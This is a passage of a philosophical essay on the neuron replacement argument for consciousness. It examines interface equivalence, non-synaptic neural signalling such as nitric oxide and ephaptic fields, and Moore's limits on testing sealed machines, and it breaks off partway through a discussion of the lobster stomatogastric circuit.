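# What the neuron replacement argument can and cannot establish about experience

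## The replacement argument and two kinds of sameness

The neuron replacement argument, from the philosophy of mind, is about what conscious experience depends on. Its proponents imagine surgeons replacing the neurons in a living brain, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work. They conclude that the person's experience would survive, and so that experience does not require living cells. Versions of the argument date back to at least 1980, and the best known comes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

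*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) begins by imagining that a silicon chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form. The chip computes a response, and other devices convert this into the electrical and chemical outputs the neuron would have produced. Next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, with an ordinary digital link between them because signals passing from one chip to the other don't need to be converted into chemical form. The silicon region keeps growing, with biochemical mechanisms only at its edge, until no neurons remain. If the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, play a part in the processing, they are replaced too. Throughout, the brain stays connected to a body, receives sensory input and moves the muscles as before.

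"Experience" here means what it is like to see red or feel pain, and philosophers call the qualities of such experience "qualia". Chalmers pictures a spectator at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. The spectator with the silicon brain cheers at the same moments and complains of the same headache. The dispute is over whether this second spectator sees or feels anything. If not, this is a case of absent qualia, in which a system has the right organization but no experience.

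### Same at the interface, different under the microscope

If a pendulum clock and a quartz clock have identical dials and both keep good time, no one can tell which is which by reading the dials. The difference is obvious once the cases are open, because one clock has a swinging weight and a train of gears and the other has a battery and a vibrating crystal.

A part's interface is all the channels through which it and its neighbours affect each other. Two parts are interface equivalent when they respond in the same way at the interface to every possible sequence of inputs. A micro-level difference is a difference in material or inner workings that examination would reveal but that never shows at the interface.

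Equivalence requires the same output for every possible input, so it depends on what counts as an input. Tilting the two clocks stops the pendulum clock but not the quartz one. If tilting counts as an input, the clocks were never equivalent; they matched only on the inputs people had tried. The same applies to a replacement unit, the artificial part that replaces a neuron or a group of neurons. A chip might reproduce a neuron's electrical pulses perfectly and still not be equivalent to it, if nearby cells respond to something else the neuron does.

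Even if the chip matches the neuron completely in function, it is still silicon, and a pathologist with a microscope could tell it from a cell. That difference may matter to experience even if it has no effect on the rest of the brain. Whether a clock is a pendulum clock depends on its mechanism, although whether it shows the right time does not. The question is whether having experience is more like showing the right time or being a pendulum clock.

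Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness will say the latter. On such a theory, experience requires living or neural material, or processes that only such material carries out. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) compares one such theory to the chemistry of water. Water is essentially H2O in its liquid phase, so another transparent, drinkable liquid would not be water even if it served the same purposes. On this theory, consciousness is likewise a certain functional organization *of neural tissue*.

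In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle had earlier compared the mind to milk production, arguing that both require a system with the right causal powers. Pylyshyn (1980), in a commentary on the paper, noted that this position relies on two grades of sameness. Anything that shares a neuron's causal powers also shares its function, but a part could share the function without the powers. Pylyshyn found the comparison unhelpful because milk is a substance, so its defining properties are naturally physical and chemical. The cases also differ because a gland that produced no milk would lack its normal output, whereas anything missing from a perfectly matched chip would make no difference to its neighbours.

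### Functional organization and its grain

Interface equivalence compares single parts. To compare whole brains, Chalmers uses the notion of functional organization, the abstract pattern of cause and effect among a system's components, inputs and outputs. Specifying one takes a number of components, a number of possible states for each, and a set of dependency rules. With time in discrete steps for simplicity, the rule for component *i* has the form

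sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

where the s's are the states of the *n* components and x is the input from outside. A further rule gives the system's outputs in terms of its components' earlier states. The list contains nothing about what the components are. Two switches with two positions each, and a lamp that lights when the positions differ, make a very small functional organization. Copper wire can realize it, and so could pipes and valves with a water wheel in place of the lamp.

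One physical system has many functional organizations, because it can be divided into parts more or less finely, or at different grains. At a very coarse grain, a brain might have just two components, its hemispheres. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do, and thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. He allows that a coarser level might also work, which causes trouble once the replacement units are larger than a neuron. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at a stated grain and are in corresponding states. Without the second condition, Chalmers remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, though the twin certainly doesn't share his experiences.

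A description of the brain's functional organization at the level of neurons treats each neuron as a single component and leaves out its internal chemistry. Replacing a neuron with an interface-equivalent unit therefore preserves that organization by definition, which doesn't show that the chemistry is irrelevant to experience.

That requires a separate claim, which Chalmers calls the principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, any system that shares a conscious system's functional organization at a fine enough grain also has qualitatively identical experiences. This is stronger than the claim that the silicon spectator has some experience, because it requires the uniforms to look red to that spectator in just the way they did before.

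### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that runs from the single chip to the spectator's experience has four steps:

1. Each replacement unit matches its neuron at the interface.
2. The whole brain, with such units in place of its neurons, therefore behaves as it did before.
3. Its reports about its experience are therefore unchanged.
4. Its experience is therefore unchanged.

To test the claim about the unit, engineers and neuroscientists have to find out what a neuron does to its neighbours, build a part that does the same, and check the result.

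Getting from matched units to a matched brain is logic, or very nearly. If every part responds as its predecessor would have to whatever reaches it, and the connections and starting states are the same, then no part ever receives anything out of the ordinary, and a change in behaviour has nowhere to begin. The inference to reports is logic too, and shorter. Saying "my head hurts" is something the lungs and mouth do, so it already falls under behaviour. (This covers the report as a string of sounds. Whether the sounds still mean anything is another matter, and the earliest version of the thought experiment turned on it.)

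Unlike the earlier steps, the final step needs a premise about consciousness, because neither the engineering nor the logic connects what a brain does with what it is like to have one. Organizational invariance would do, but anyone who thinks that neurons matter will reject it, and simply assuming it would beg the question. Chalmers argues for it indirectly, contending that if it were false, experience could fade away, or flip back and forth, in a rational and attentive subject who never noticed.

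Searle's (1992) version of the story, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, shows how much the argument depends on that premise. Doctors implant silicon chips in a patient's failing visual cortex, and then in the rest of the brain as it goes on deteriorating. Searle describes several ways the story might end and holds that none can be excluded a priori. In one, the patient's mental life continues. In another, the chips preserve all the input-output functions while consciousness shrinks to nothing. Partway through, the patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Someone who accepts this second ending can grant that the units match and that behaviour and reports stay the same, but must reject the conclusion about experience.

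Searle also imagines that the mind stays intact while the body becomes paralysed, so that the doctors take a fully conscious patient for brain-dead. Here the argument fails at a much earlier step. The patient's behaviour has changed, so the new parts cannot have matched the old ones in every respect that affects the muscles. As Chalmers points out, organizational invariance does not apply to this patient, because the chips have not preserved the organization.

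In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) attributes to Searle the view that experience would gradually vanish. In his book, Searle offers this only as one conceivable outcome among others. He thinks it "empirically absurd" that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, but he presents this as an empirical opinion that the thought experiment cannot establish.

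### From a reply to Searle to a general principle

Searle calls the replacement story "something of an old chestnut" and says he does not know who first used it. The earliest version that Chalmers cites is Pylyshyn's, which is about meaning rather than experience and came from the debate over Searle's Chinese Room. In the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese passes for a speaker by following written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. He also emphasized the brain's material, and Pylyshyn thought this emphasis had a strange consequence. If more and more of your brain cells were replaced with chips that had the same input-output function, you would go on speaking exactly as you do now, but you would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn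 found this astonishing and counted it against Searle's view.

Savitt took up the theme in the same journal in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also lists a 1984 paper by Cole and Foelber, and combines neuron replacement with the Chinese Room in the case of a patient called Otto. Surgeons replace Otto's failing neurons with artificial ones, which Searle, sitting in the Chinese Room, unknowingly operates by radio. Nobody around Otto will notice any difference, but the question is whether Otto will.

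*Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda 1985) replaces the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi instead of electronics. These tiny people each keep track of the state their neuron would have been in and call it out to the others. After a trillion or so operations, none of the original matter of Fred's brain is left. By then most of the homunculi have put away the instruments they used to manipulate real neurons, since they now deal only with one another. Similarly, two of Chalmers's chips no longer need a neural interface between them once they are side by side.

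The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of replacement. In a passage from his book *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in The New York Review of Books, a robot surgeon transfers the work of a conscious patient's brain to a computer, a small part at a time. The patient gets a pushbutton to "test drive" each piece of the simulation against the original tissue. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec argues that replacement is attractive because people who want to keep up with superintelligent machines will find protein and slow-switching neurons a poor material to be built from. The pushbutton is a limited safeguard, because if the simulation matches the tissue at its interface, the patient will report that all is well whether or not anything has happened to the experience.

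Chalmers's 1995 paper, and his book *The Conscious Mind* a year later, turned this material into an argument for a general principle. The principle concerns nomological possibility, meaning what the actual laws of nature permit. A spaceship that travels faster than light, for example, can be described without contradiction, but the laws rule it out. Chalmers accepts that a functional isomorph without experience is at least intelligible, and he leaves open whether it is logically possible, but he denies that the laws of nature permit one. Searle's shrinking consciousness is therefore not a counterexample as it stands, because Searle claims only that it is conceivable. The principle also doesn't depend on whether surgeons ever learn to replace a neuron, since the laws may permit something that no technology can achieve.

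Even about the laws, Chalmers offers what he calls a plausibility argument. He thinks proof is generally unavailable in matters of consciousness, since nobody can strictly disprove the hypothesis that the universe contains only one conscious being. An opponent can still believe in absent qualia, and the thought experiments are meant to show what else the opponent must then believe. Chalmers compares them to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to address, though it doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

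The principle is also conditional. Mogensen observes that it could hold even if the laws of nature allowed no isomorph of a conscious brain except those made of neurons, glia and the like. Someone could fully accept organizational invariance and still expect the silicon spectator never to exist, because they think no chip could affect its neighbours in all the ways a neuron does.

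## Specifying what a neuron's neighbours can detect

Building a replacement unit requires a list of every way a neuron affects the cells around it and every way those cells affect the neuron. The list can omit the greyish-pink colour of brain tissue, since no cell responds to it. Electrical pulses clearly belong on it. Most of the dispute is about what else belongs on the list, and whether anything but a neuron could do it all.

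The list of what a neuron's neighbours can detect would be very short if the "neuron doctrine" were true. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the term, this is the view that electrical pulses are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition and consciousness. Critics point to several other ways neurons affect their surroundings, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

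### From one neuron to another

An action potential, or spike, is a brief reversal of the voltage across a neuron's membrane that travels along its output fibre, the axon. The axon usually ends at a synapse, a junction where the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter crosses a narrow gap, binds to the next cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Timing also matters, because two inputs that arrive together may set off a spike when the same inputs, several milliseconds apart, would not. A replacement unit that sends the right spikes slightly late therefore does not match its neuron.

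Engineers have already copied some of a neuron's electrical behaviour. Discover's *A New Silicon Chip Might One Day Replace Damaged Brain Cells* describes chips modelled on ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. Under 60 kinds of electrical stimulation, the chips behaved almost exactly like individual neurons from the hippocampus and the respiratory system. This match is electrical, but neurons also affect each other in other ways.

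*Fields or firings?* lists four routes by which one neuron can change another's voltage: synapses, gap junctions (tiny channels that let ions flow directly between adjacent cells), particles diffusing through the fluid outside the cells, and electric fields acting across that fluid. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) points out that a local spike in a dendrite, one of the neuron's branching input fibres, can release transmitter nearby, though it rarely affects the cell body. A chip that copied only the axon's output would omit this release of transmitter.

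Some chemical transmitters also act beyond the synapse. The neuroscientist Anil Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain. In a passage quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block mentions the slow spread of transmitters into the surrounding fluid and the many types of molecule that pass through gap junctions. Block thinks simulating such mechanisms in real time in a small space may be difficult or impossible, though he then sets the problem aside for the sake of argument.

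Nitric oxide spreads even more freely. Active neurons make this gas, which passes straight through cell membranes and can therefore reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that made it. Cao cites experiments by Steinert and colleagues, who reported in 2008 that nitric oxide regulates the excitability of the receiving cell at a synapse, and in 2011 that this regulation depends on activity. Cao also cites work by Garthwaite and colleagues (2006) on nitric oxide that travels from blood vessels to axons. These findings about particular cells and fibres are good evidence that the channel exists, but they do not establish how heavily the brain as a whole relies on it.

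### Electric fields

Current flowing across a neuron's membrane changes the voltage in the fluid outside, which influences other cells in that fluid. Neuroscientists call this influence ephaptic coupling.

The evidence that neurons affect their neighbours through electric fields is strongest where the anatomy favours the effect. *Neuron matters* credits studies of the Mauthner cell, a large neuron in the goldfish, with the first clear demonstration. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* takes a similar arrangement in the vertebrate cerebellum as its reference case. There, a basket cell forms a cap around the place where a Purkinje cell starts its spikes. The cap confines the current, so a spike in the basket cell makes the fluid there more positive and quickly inhibits the Purkinje cell. An artificial basket cell that released its transmitter perfectly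 but produced no field would not deliver this inhibition.

In more ordinary tissue the effect is small but measurable. *The goo that binds us* describes experiments on slices of rat hippocampus in which fields of 1–5 millivolts per millimetre, a strength that also occurs in living brains, shifted the timing of spikes by 1–3 milliseconds and changed firing rates by a few per cent. The paper argues for a field theory of consciousness, but the measurements do not depend on that theory. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* reports that in rodent and human cortex, excitatory pyramidal cells synchronise with both slow and fast fields, while two inhibitory types synchronise mostly with fast ones. A chip with one standard sensitivity to fields therefore could not replace every type of neuron.

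Larger claims about electric fields have weaker support. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023) concludes that fields in two areas of the cortex guided the neurons during a spatial memory task. The researchers found related memory patterns across the two areas in the computed electric fields but not in the recorded voltages. They inferred the fields' influence from recordings and modelling rather than by altering a field and watching the neurons respond.

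A replacement unit would have to respond to the local electric field and contribute to it. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, observe that the usual computer models calculate the membrane's behaviour and the outside field separately, and so neglect the effect of each on the other. Their method solves for the cell's interior, its membrane and the fluid outside together. The unit would also have to conduct current much as the old cell did, since an insulating lump in the tissue would distort the fields around other cells.

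### Glia, blood supply and slow change

Some of a neuron's neighbours are glial cells. Perea and Araque (2007), whom Cao cites, found that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, increase transmitter release at single synapses in the hippocampus. Cao also reports that astrocytes in fruit flies directly control startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. Han and colleagues (2013) grafted human glial progenitor cells into the forebrains of mice and found that the adult animals learned better. Researchers still argue about how astrocytes send their signals, but these results leave little doubt that astrocytes affect neurons. A surgeon who replaces only neurons must therefore make each chip work with the glia around it.

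Neurons also draw fuel and oxygen from the blood, and blood flow rises where they are active. Blood flow may in turn affect neurons, an idea Moore and Cao (2008) call the hemo-neural hypothesis. This is less well established than the effect of neurons on blood flow. Metabolic products can also be signals. ATP carries energy inside cells, but astrocytes also release it, and it then acts on neurons. A chip that ran on a battery would use no oxygen and release no ATP, and the vessels and cells next to it could respond to the difference.

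Metabolism can affect the spikes themselves. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) on spikes that protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A silicon chip doesn't need this protection, but the neuron's neighbours would have received those spikes. To match the neuron, the chip would have to keep track of what the missing cell's metabolism would have been doing and send the spikes when that cell would have needed them.

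Finally, synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity within bounds. These changes affect neighbouring neurons, which is about as well established as anything in neuroscience, though the effects may take hours or days to appear. Cao proposes counting such internal changes as part of a unit's output, because a unit that changes its own state also changes how it will respond later. Interface equivalence already covers this, since it requires the same responses to every possible *sequence* of inputs, including one that lasts a month. A chip with fixed settings might match a neuron's responses for an afternoon and still not meet that requirement.

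### Could anything but a neuron do all this?

Cao's paper is about multiple realizability, the thesis that systems with very different physical constitutions can have the same kinds of mental state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao thinks it is much less probable, because what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of, and neurons have to do a great deal.

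Nitric oxide shows how the limits arise. Suppose a chip replaces one neuron among living neighbours. When the neuron would have released nitric oxide, the chip must release either nitric oxide or another substance that acts on the neighbours' chemistry in the same way, so a digital message won't work. The chip must also respond to nitric oxide from elsewhere. The gas could affect the original neuron at any of its branches, so a single sensor where the cell body used to be would miss most of what happened. The gas also used to pass through the neuron, so a sealed casing would leave less of it for the cells behind.

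A digital simulation of the surroundings would avoid the need for real gas, but it would have to keep track of the concentration at many places. With time in discrete steps, a simple rule for place *j* is

cⱼ(t+1) = (1 − k)cⱼ(t) + d Σₗ[cₗ(t) − cⱼ(t)] + pⱼ(t),

where *c* is the concentration, *k* is the fraction that chemical reactions remove at each step, *d* measures how easily the gas spreads, the sum runs over adjacent places *l*, and *p* is new production. In the earlier notation for functional organization, these concentrations are extra states alongside the states of the neurons, and the rules for the neurons now depend on them as well.

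Seth concludes from Cao's example that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of locations. That may overstate the number needed. Diffusion often makes the concentration nearly the same at nearby points, so a coarse set of detection points might be enough. How far apart they could be depends on how sensitive the neighbours are to small differences in concentration, which would have to be measured in real neurons.

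Nitric oxide is only one requirement, and Cao's case depends on how the requirements combine. Cao argues that evolution has left the brain's metabolic and informational processes "inextricably intertwined", so an engineer could not work through the functions one at a time. ATP, for example, is both a fuel and a signal, so a replacement part that handles it correctly as a signal must also deal with its effects on the energy supply. Later functions evolved around earlier ones and now depend on details that may once have been accidental. Cao calls this generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

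Something similar can happen in silicon. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used an evolutionary search to configure reprogrammable chips to perform various tasks. Some of the successful configurations depended on where components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Thompson had not designed in either dependence. The search kept any configuration that worked, including those that relied on side effects. A copy based only on such a chip's wiring diagram would fail. Evolution has had far longer to build dependencies of this kind into brains.

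Cao concludes that only something very like a neuron may be able to fill a neuron's role. Cao grants that the brain's colour has no function, but suspects that no collection of substances that together look green could duplicate all the properties that do have a function. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate. Even if a neuron's neighbours cannot detect a property, every material that can do the neuron's job may have it.

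The step from "every function narrows the choice" to "only neurons are left" is an empirical conjecture, as Cao would agree. A substitute might use several devices where the neuron uses one molecule, such as a reservoir of gas, electrodes to produce the field and a small burner to consume the right amount of oxygen. Cao would presumably reply that these would take up too much space or work too slowly. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and behaviour depends on getting responses out on time. But the substitute only has to have the same effects on its neighbours as the neuron, and there may be a way to produce them that takes less computing than simulating the neuron's proteins.

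Researchers disagree about how many biological details matter. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) hypothesizes that the brain's algorithms, even at the level of single neurons, may depend on relatively few of them. It compares the other details to the doping of silicon, which is vital to a computer chip but doesn't restrict which algorithms the chip can run. As evidence, it cites the surprising success of simple network models that leave out most of the biology. This is a serious challenge to Cao if the goal is to understand what a neuron contributes to a task. The challenge is weaker when the goal is to replace the neuron, because a model can explain how a neuron responds to a picture and still be useless as a replacement part. Cao is also agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and doubts only that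 the full range of what a brain does can be reproduced.

Cao's argument is compatible with the view that functional organization is the basis of experience. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* contrasts Cao with Block, who thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function. Cao thinks biology matters only because nothing else can perform that function.

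### Speed, and the case for a finer grain

In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parra (2025) draws on physics to reach a similar conclusion. Parra argues that ephaptic coupling gives the brain's electric field a causal role, and that fields can process information almost instantaneously. A substitute would have to produce the right outputs at the right speed. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognize pedestrians is not equivalent to one that takes milliseconds, even if it recognizes them correctly.

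Someone simulating a whole brain could try slowing everything down and preserving only the relative timing. Parra answers that, past a certain level of detail, simulating even simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe. A replacement unit can't be slowed down in this way because it must keep up with its living neighbours.

However, the demand is less severe than Parra makes it sound. Fields spread extremely fast, but cells respond to them more slowly, and the effects in the rat hippocampus were shifts of a millisecond or more, so the unit only has to be fast enough for its neighbours. It also doesn't have to calculate how its field spreads through living tissue, because if electrodes produce the right currents in the right places, the field will spread as it should. Nor does interface equivalence require the unit to reproduce a neuron's full causal behaviour. Parra says,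 plausibly, that only a laser beam can reproduce the full causal behaviour of a laser beam, but if the only thing in the beam's path is a light sensor, a suitable lamp may have exactly the same effect.

In a comment on Parra's post, Mitchell Porter replied that the extra processes in a neuron do not threaten the computational theory of mind. He wrote that an artificial substitute may need to represent them, but that this only means making the simulation "a little more fine-grained" than people used to think necessary. Porter has other objections to the theory, so he had no stake in defending it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* allows for a similar reading, in which opposing the neuron doctrine only restricts which algorithms might produce consciousness.

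Parra answered that Porter's argument relied heavily on the phrase "a little more", and that if consciousness is itself a substrate, any emulation that leaves out the finer levels will not be that substrate and so will not be conscious. But Porter's point was about what a substitute has to do, so a claim about what it has to be changes the subject. Someone who already thinks that consciousness is a particular physical substance will reject even a substitute whose neighbours detect no difference from a neuron, whatever the facts about fields and speed. Porter seems to be right on the narrower question, since each newly discovered channel is something else to copy. However, each one also makes the copy harder to build, and "a little more" doesn't specify how much harder.

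### What Chalmers can grant, and what it costs

Chalmers has two replies to objections of this kind. One is to replace the glial cells too, and the same would go for anything else on the list that does some of the processing. In his later book *Reality+*, he similarly promises that a simulation of a brain will include any physical process that affects how the brain functions.

Chalmers's other reply is to people who think that no silicon part could do the job. He sees little evidence for that view, but says it would not affect organizational invariance if it were true. The principle is conditional, like the rule that any planet with the Earth's mass and radius has the Earth's surface gravity (ignoring rotation). That rule would be true even if the universe contained no other such planet. If silicon can't duplicate what neurons do, silicon brains are not isomorphs and the principle doesn't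 apply to them. Cao explicitly agrees that the case against multiple realizability is compatible with organizational invariance.

Many defenders of biological views can therefore accept the principle. In a 2026 report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd finds that many of them deny that a chip could be a functional isomorph of a neuron, and that most biological views could count as fine-grained functionalism.

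But Chalmers supports the principle by asking what would happen to experience during a replacement. If the laws of nature rule out every such replacement, the thought experiment describes something that could never happen, and Seth complains that it is hard to learn about the actual world by "just imagining" such cases. The principle would survive, but with much less reason to believe it. Chalmers argues that gradual replacement will surely be possible between *some* systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. That is a fair point about arbitrariness, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a chip is one of those systems.

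The proponent of replacement faces a dilemma over how much the interface should include. If it includes only spikes and synaptic transmitters, engineers may well be able to build the unit, but it will ignore nitric oxide, produce the wrong electric field and draw the wrong amount of blood. Its neighbours will then behave differently, perhaps only slightly at first, so the patient's behaviour and reports are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

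If the interface instead includes everything, the guarantee returns, but fewer substitutes are possible. Parra mentions a finding that xenon, an anaesthetic, is much less effective when its isotopes have nuclear spin than when they don't. Xenon reaches neurons from the blood. If it counts as an input, a perfectly equivalent chip has to respond to xenon and distinguish between its isotopes. With enough such requirements, the argument may show only that a person could survive having their neurons replaced with other neurons.

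It is sensible to draw the line somewhere in between, at the channels that make a difference in a living brain under the conditions it actually meets. But Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with first persuading him on these matters, denies that any line gives perfect sameness. Even one more millisecond of delay is a difference, and one can always ask about a smaller one. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees, so the idea of a perfect duplicate in a different material makes no real sense. Chalmers's answer is that neurons are noisy anyway, so a substitute need only be as reliable as the original. Whether that is enough depends on what small errors do across billions of units. In any case, strict interface equivalence is an ideal that a real unit could at best approach.

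The digital links between Chalmers's neighbouring chips reduce what a wide interface requires. Nitric oxide doesn't have to pass between the chips, as long as the link carries all the information the gas would have carried. Real chemistry is needed only at the edge of the replaced region, where silicon meets living cells.

The boundary between chips and living tissue is thicker than one cell, because gases and fields reach past the nearest neighbour. A chip some way inside the replaced region may still have to supply nitric oxide to living tissue outside it. The demands are also heaviest at the start, because the first chip has living cells on every side and must match all of their chemistry in the space of one neuron. A brain made entirely of chips needs chemical connections only with the body and its blood supply. The finished brain could therefore be possible even if the first few steps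 towards it are impossible for lack of room. Chalmers regards this as a technical obstacle with no clear bearing on the principle, and the principle would still apply to the finished brain. But no series of possible brains would lead up to it, and the argument was supposed to persuade doubters by means of that series.

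## Testing a replacement unit

Suppose engineers have built a unit to handle every channel on their list. Before a surgeon implants it, someone has to check it against the neuron. Interface equivalence requires the unit to respond as the neuron would to every possible sequence of inputs, and nobody can try them all. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a simple kind of machine by trying some of them.

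### Moore's sealed machines

Moore's paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, imagines an experimenter who can operate a machine but can't open it. The machine has a number of internal states. At each step it takes an input, gives an output and moves to its next state, according to two rules:

y(t) = g(s(t), x(t)) and s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)),

where x is the input, s the state and y the output. (In Moore's own version the output depends on the state alone, which makes little difference here.) The experimenter chooses the inputs, records the outputs and tries to work out which machine is in the box.

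Without further information about a replacement unit, no finite test can show that it will always behave as required, because some possible machine would pass the test and fail on the next input. For example, a machine that has copied a thousand inputs may be a simple copier, or it may be one that starts reversing inputs after the first thousand. A test of two thousand inputs would expose the second machine, but not one that starts reversing them after three thousand.

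Knowing a limit on the number of states helps, because a machine that goes wrong only after a long delay needs extra states to count the delay. Moore's result makes this exact. Suppose one machine has at most *n* states and another at most *m*, and each begins in a known state. If any sequence of inputs makes them respond differently, then some sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 1 inputs does.

The proof sorts the *n* + *m* states of both machines into groups, starting with all of them in one group. In the first round, two states stay together only if each input produces the same output from both. In each later round, two states stay together only if they were together before and every input takes them to states that were also together. After *k* rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no test of *k* inputs can separate them.

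If a round splits no group, the next round applies the same rule to the same groups, so no later round splits any either. Every round before that adds at least one group. The process starts with one group and can never have more than *n* + *m*, since no group is empty, so the splitting finishes within *n* + *m* − 1 rounds. If the two machines' starting states are still in the same group at that point, no test of any length will separate them.

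Two hypothetical units, A and B, take 0s and 1s as inputs. Unit A has one state and copies each input. Unit B also copies its inputs, except that on the 51st consecutive 1 it outputs a 0 and restarts its count. B needs 51 states, one for each count from 0 to 50.

The first round of splitting removes only the state in which B has received fifty 1s, because only that state gives a wrong output immediately. The second round removes the state with forty-nine, which is one step behind. Each round removes one more state, and B's starting state separates from A's only in the 51st, so the shortest test that distinguishes the units is fifty-one 1s. Moore's bound is 1 + 51 − 1 = 51, which is exact in this case.

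At a thousand inputs a second, that test takes about a twentieth of a second, but only a tester who knows about the counter would think of running it. Suppose instead that the tester feeds in 0s and 1s at random. Let E(k) be the average number of inputs needed to get *k* consecutive 1s. Once there are *k* − 1 in a row, the next input completes the run half the time, and otherwise the tester has to start again. So

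E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + ½E(k), which gives E(k) = 2E(k−1) + 2.

Since E(1) = 2, E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2. A run of 51 consecutive 1s therefore takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ inputs on average, or roughly 143,000 years at a thousand inputs a second. Until that run occurs, A and B produce identical records. Trying every sequence of 51 inputs, with a fresh start for each, would take about 3.6 million years. Moore's bound limits the length of the decisive test but doesn't show which test of that length is decisive.

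Given the diagrams of both units, a computer could carry out the splitting for 52 states and find the test almost at once. Engineers would have the diagram of their own chip, but they don't have one for the neuron. No amount of testing from outside can establish the limit on the number of states either. Strictly speaking, a neuron has infinitely many states, because its voltages and concentrations vary continuously. Noise presumably makes the finest differences irrelevant, but that is a claim about the physics of neurons and needs its own evidence.

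Unit B is less contrived than it may look, because particular past inputs also change how real neurons respond. A short burst of rapid stimulation can strengthen a synapse for hours, so a tester who never delivered such a burst would approve a chip with connections of fixed strength.

### Differences that no test reveals

Unit C copies every input, as A does, but it also contains a switch that flips each time a 1 comes in. The switch gives C two states, but C copies its input in both, so the splitting procedure never separates them from each other or from A's single state. C will pass as a substitute for A however long the testing goes on, even though anyone who opened it would find a switch that A lacks.

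For any machine, merging the states that no test can distinguish gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. A tester who knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states can identify that smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. But infinitely many larger machines behave in the same way, and the tests can't determine which one is being tested.

Better testing can't settle the dispute between Chalmers and someone with a biological theory of consciousness, because C's switch is a purely micro-level difference. Testing can support the claim that the unit matches at the interface, but it provides no evidence about whether the switch matters to experience. It also doesn't settle how detailed a description of functional organization should be, and A and C differ in functional organization only if the description is detailed enough to include the switch.

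Moore found another, more practical limit. It affects, for example, a machine with three states, P, Q and R. In P it always outputs 0, in R it always outputs 1, and in Q it outputs whatever the input is. After any input, it moves to Q and stays there. A single well-chosen input can distinguish any two of these states. But if the machine starts in Q and the tester doesn't know this, an input of 0 produces 0, as it would in P, and an input of 1 produces 1, as it would in R. Either way, the machine is then in Q with no trace of where it began, so a second input can't reveal its starting state. The tester would need a second copy of the machine in the same starting state.

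There is only one copy of a living neuron. Stimulating it alters its chemistry and may alter its synapses, and nobody can return it to its earlier condition. Yet the surgeon has to start the replacement unit in the right state, because functional isomorphs must be in corresponding states. Moore also proved that if a tester has a machine's diagram, and every two of its states can be told apart, some experiment will establish which state the machine is in at the *end* of the experiment. A surgeon could therefore try to match the neuron's state at the end of the tests, but would still need a good diagram of the neuron.

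Moore's machines are also free of noise, whereas a neuron may respond differently to the same input. The tester then has to compare frequencies, and small differences take many trials to detect. If a neuron fails to fire once in a hundred trials and the chip fails twice in a hundred, the tester needs a little over two thousand trials on each to have a good chance of telling them apart. To set a fair standard, the tester could repeat the same input, measure how well the neuron's responses agree with one another, and require the chip's responses to agree with the neuron's equally well. This is in the spirit of Chalmers's remark that a substitute need only be as reliable as the original, and it at least makes that requirement measurable.

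### Different circuits with the same rhythm

In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls movements of the gut. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, repeating about every second and a half in lobsters. Neuroscientists understand this circuit unusually well, so it is useful for studying how much we can learn about a biological system's parts from its output.

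Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third. They also tried five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost still. The combinations made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months to simulate and classify.

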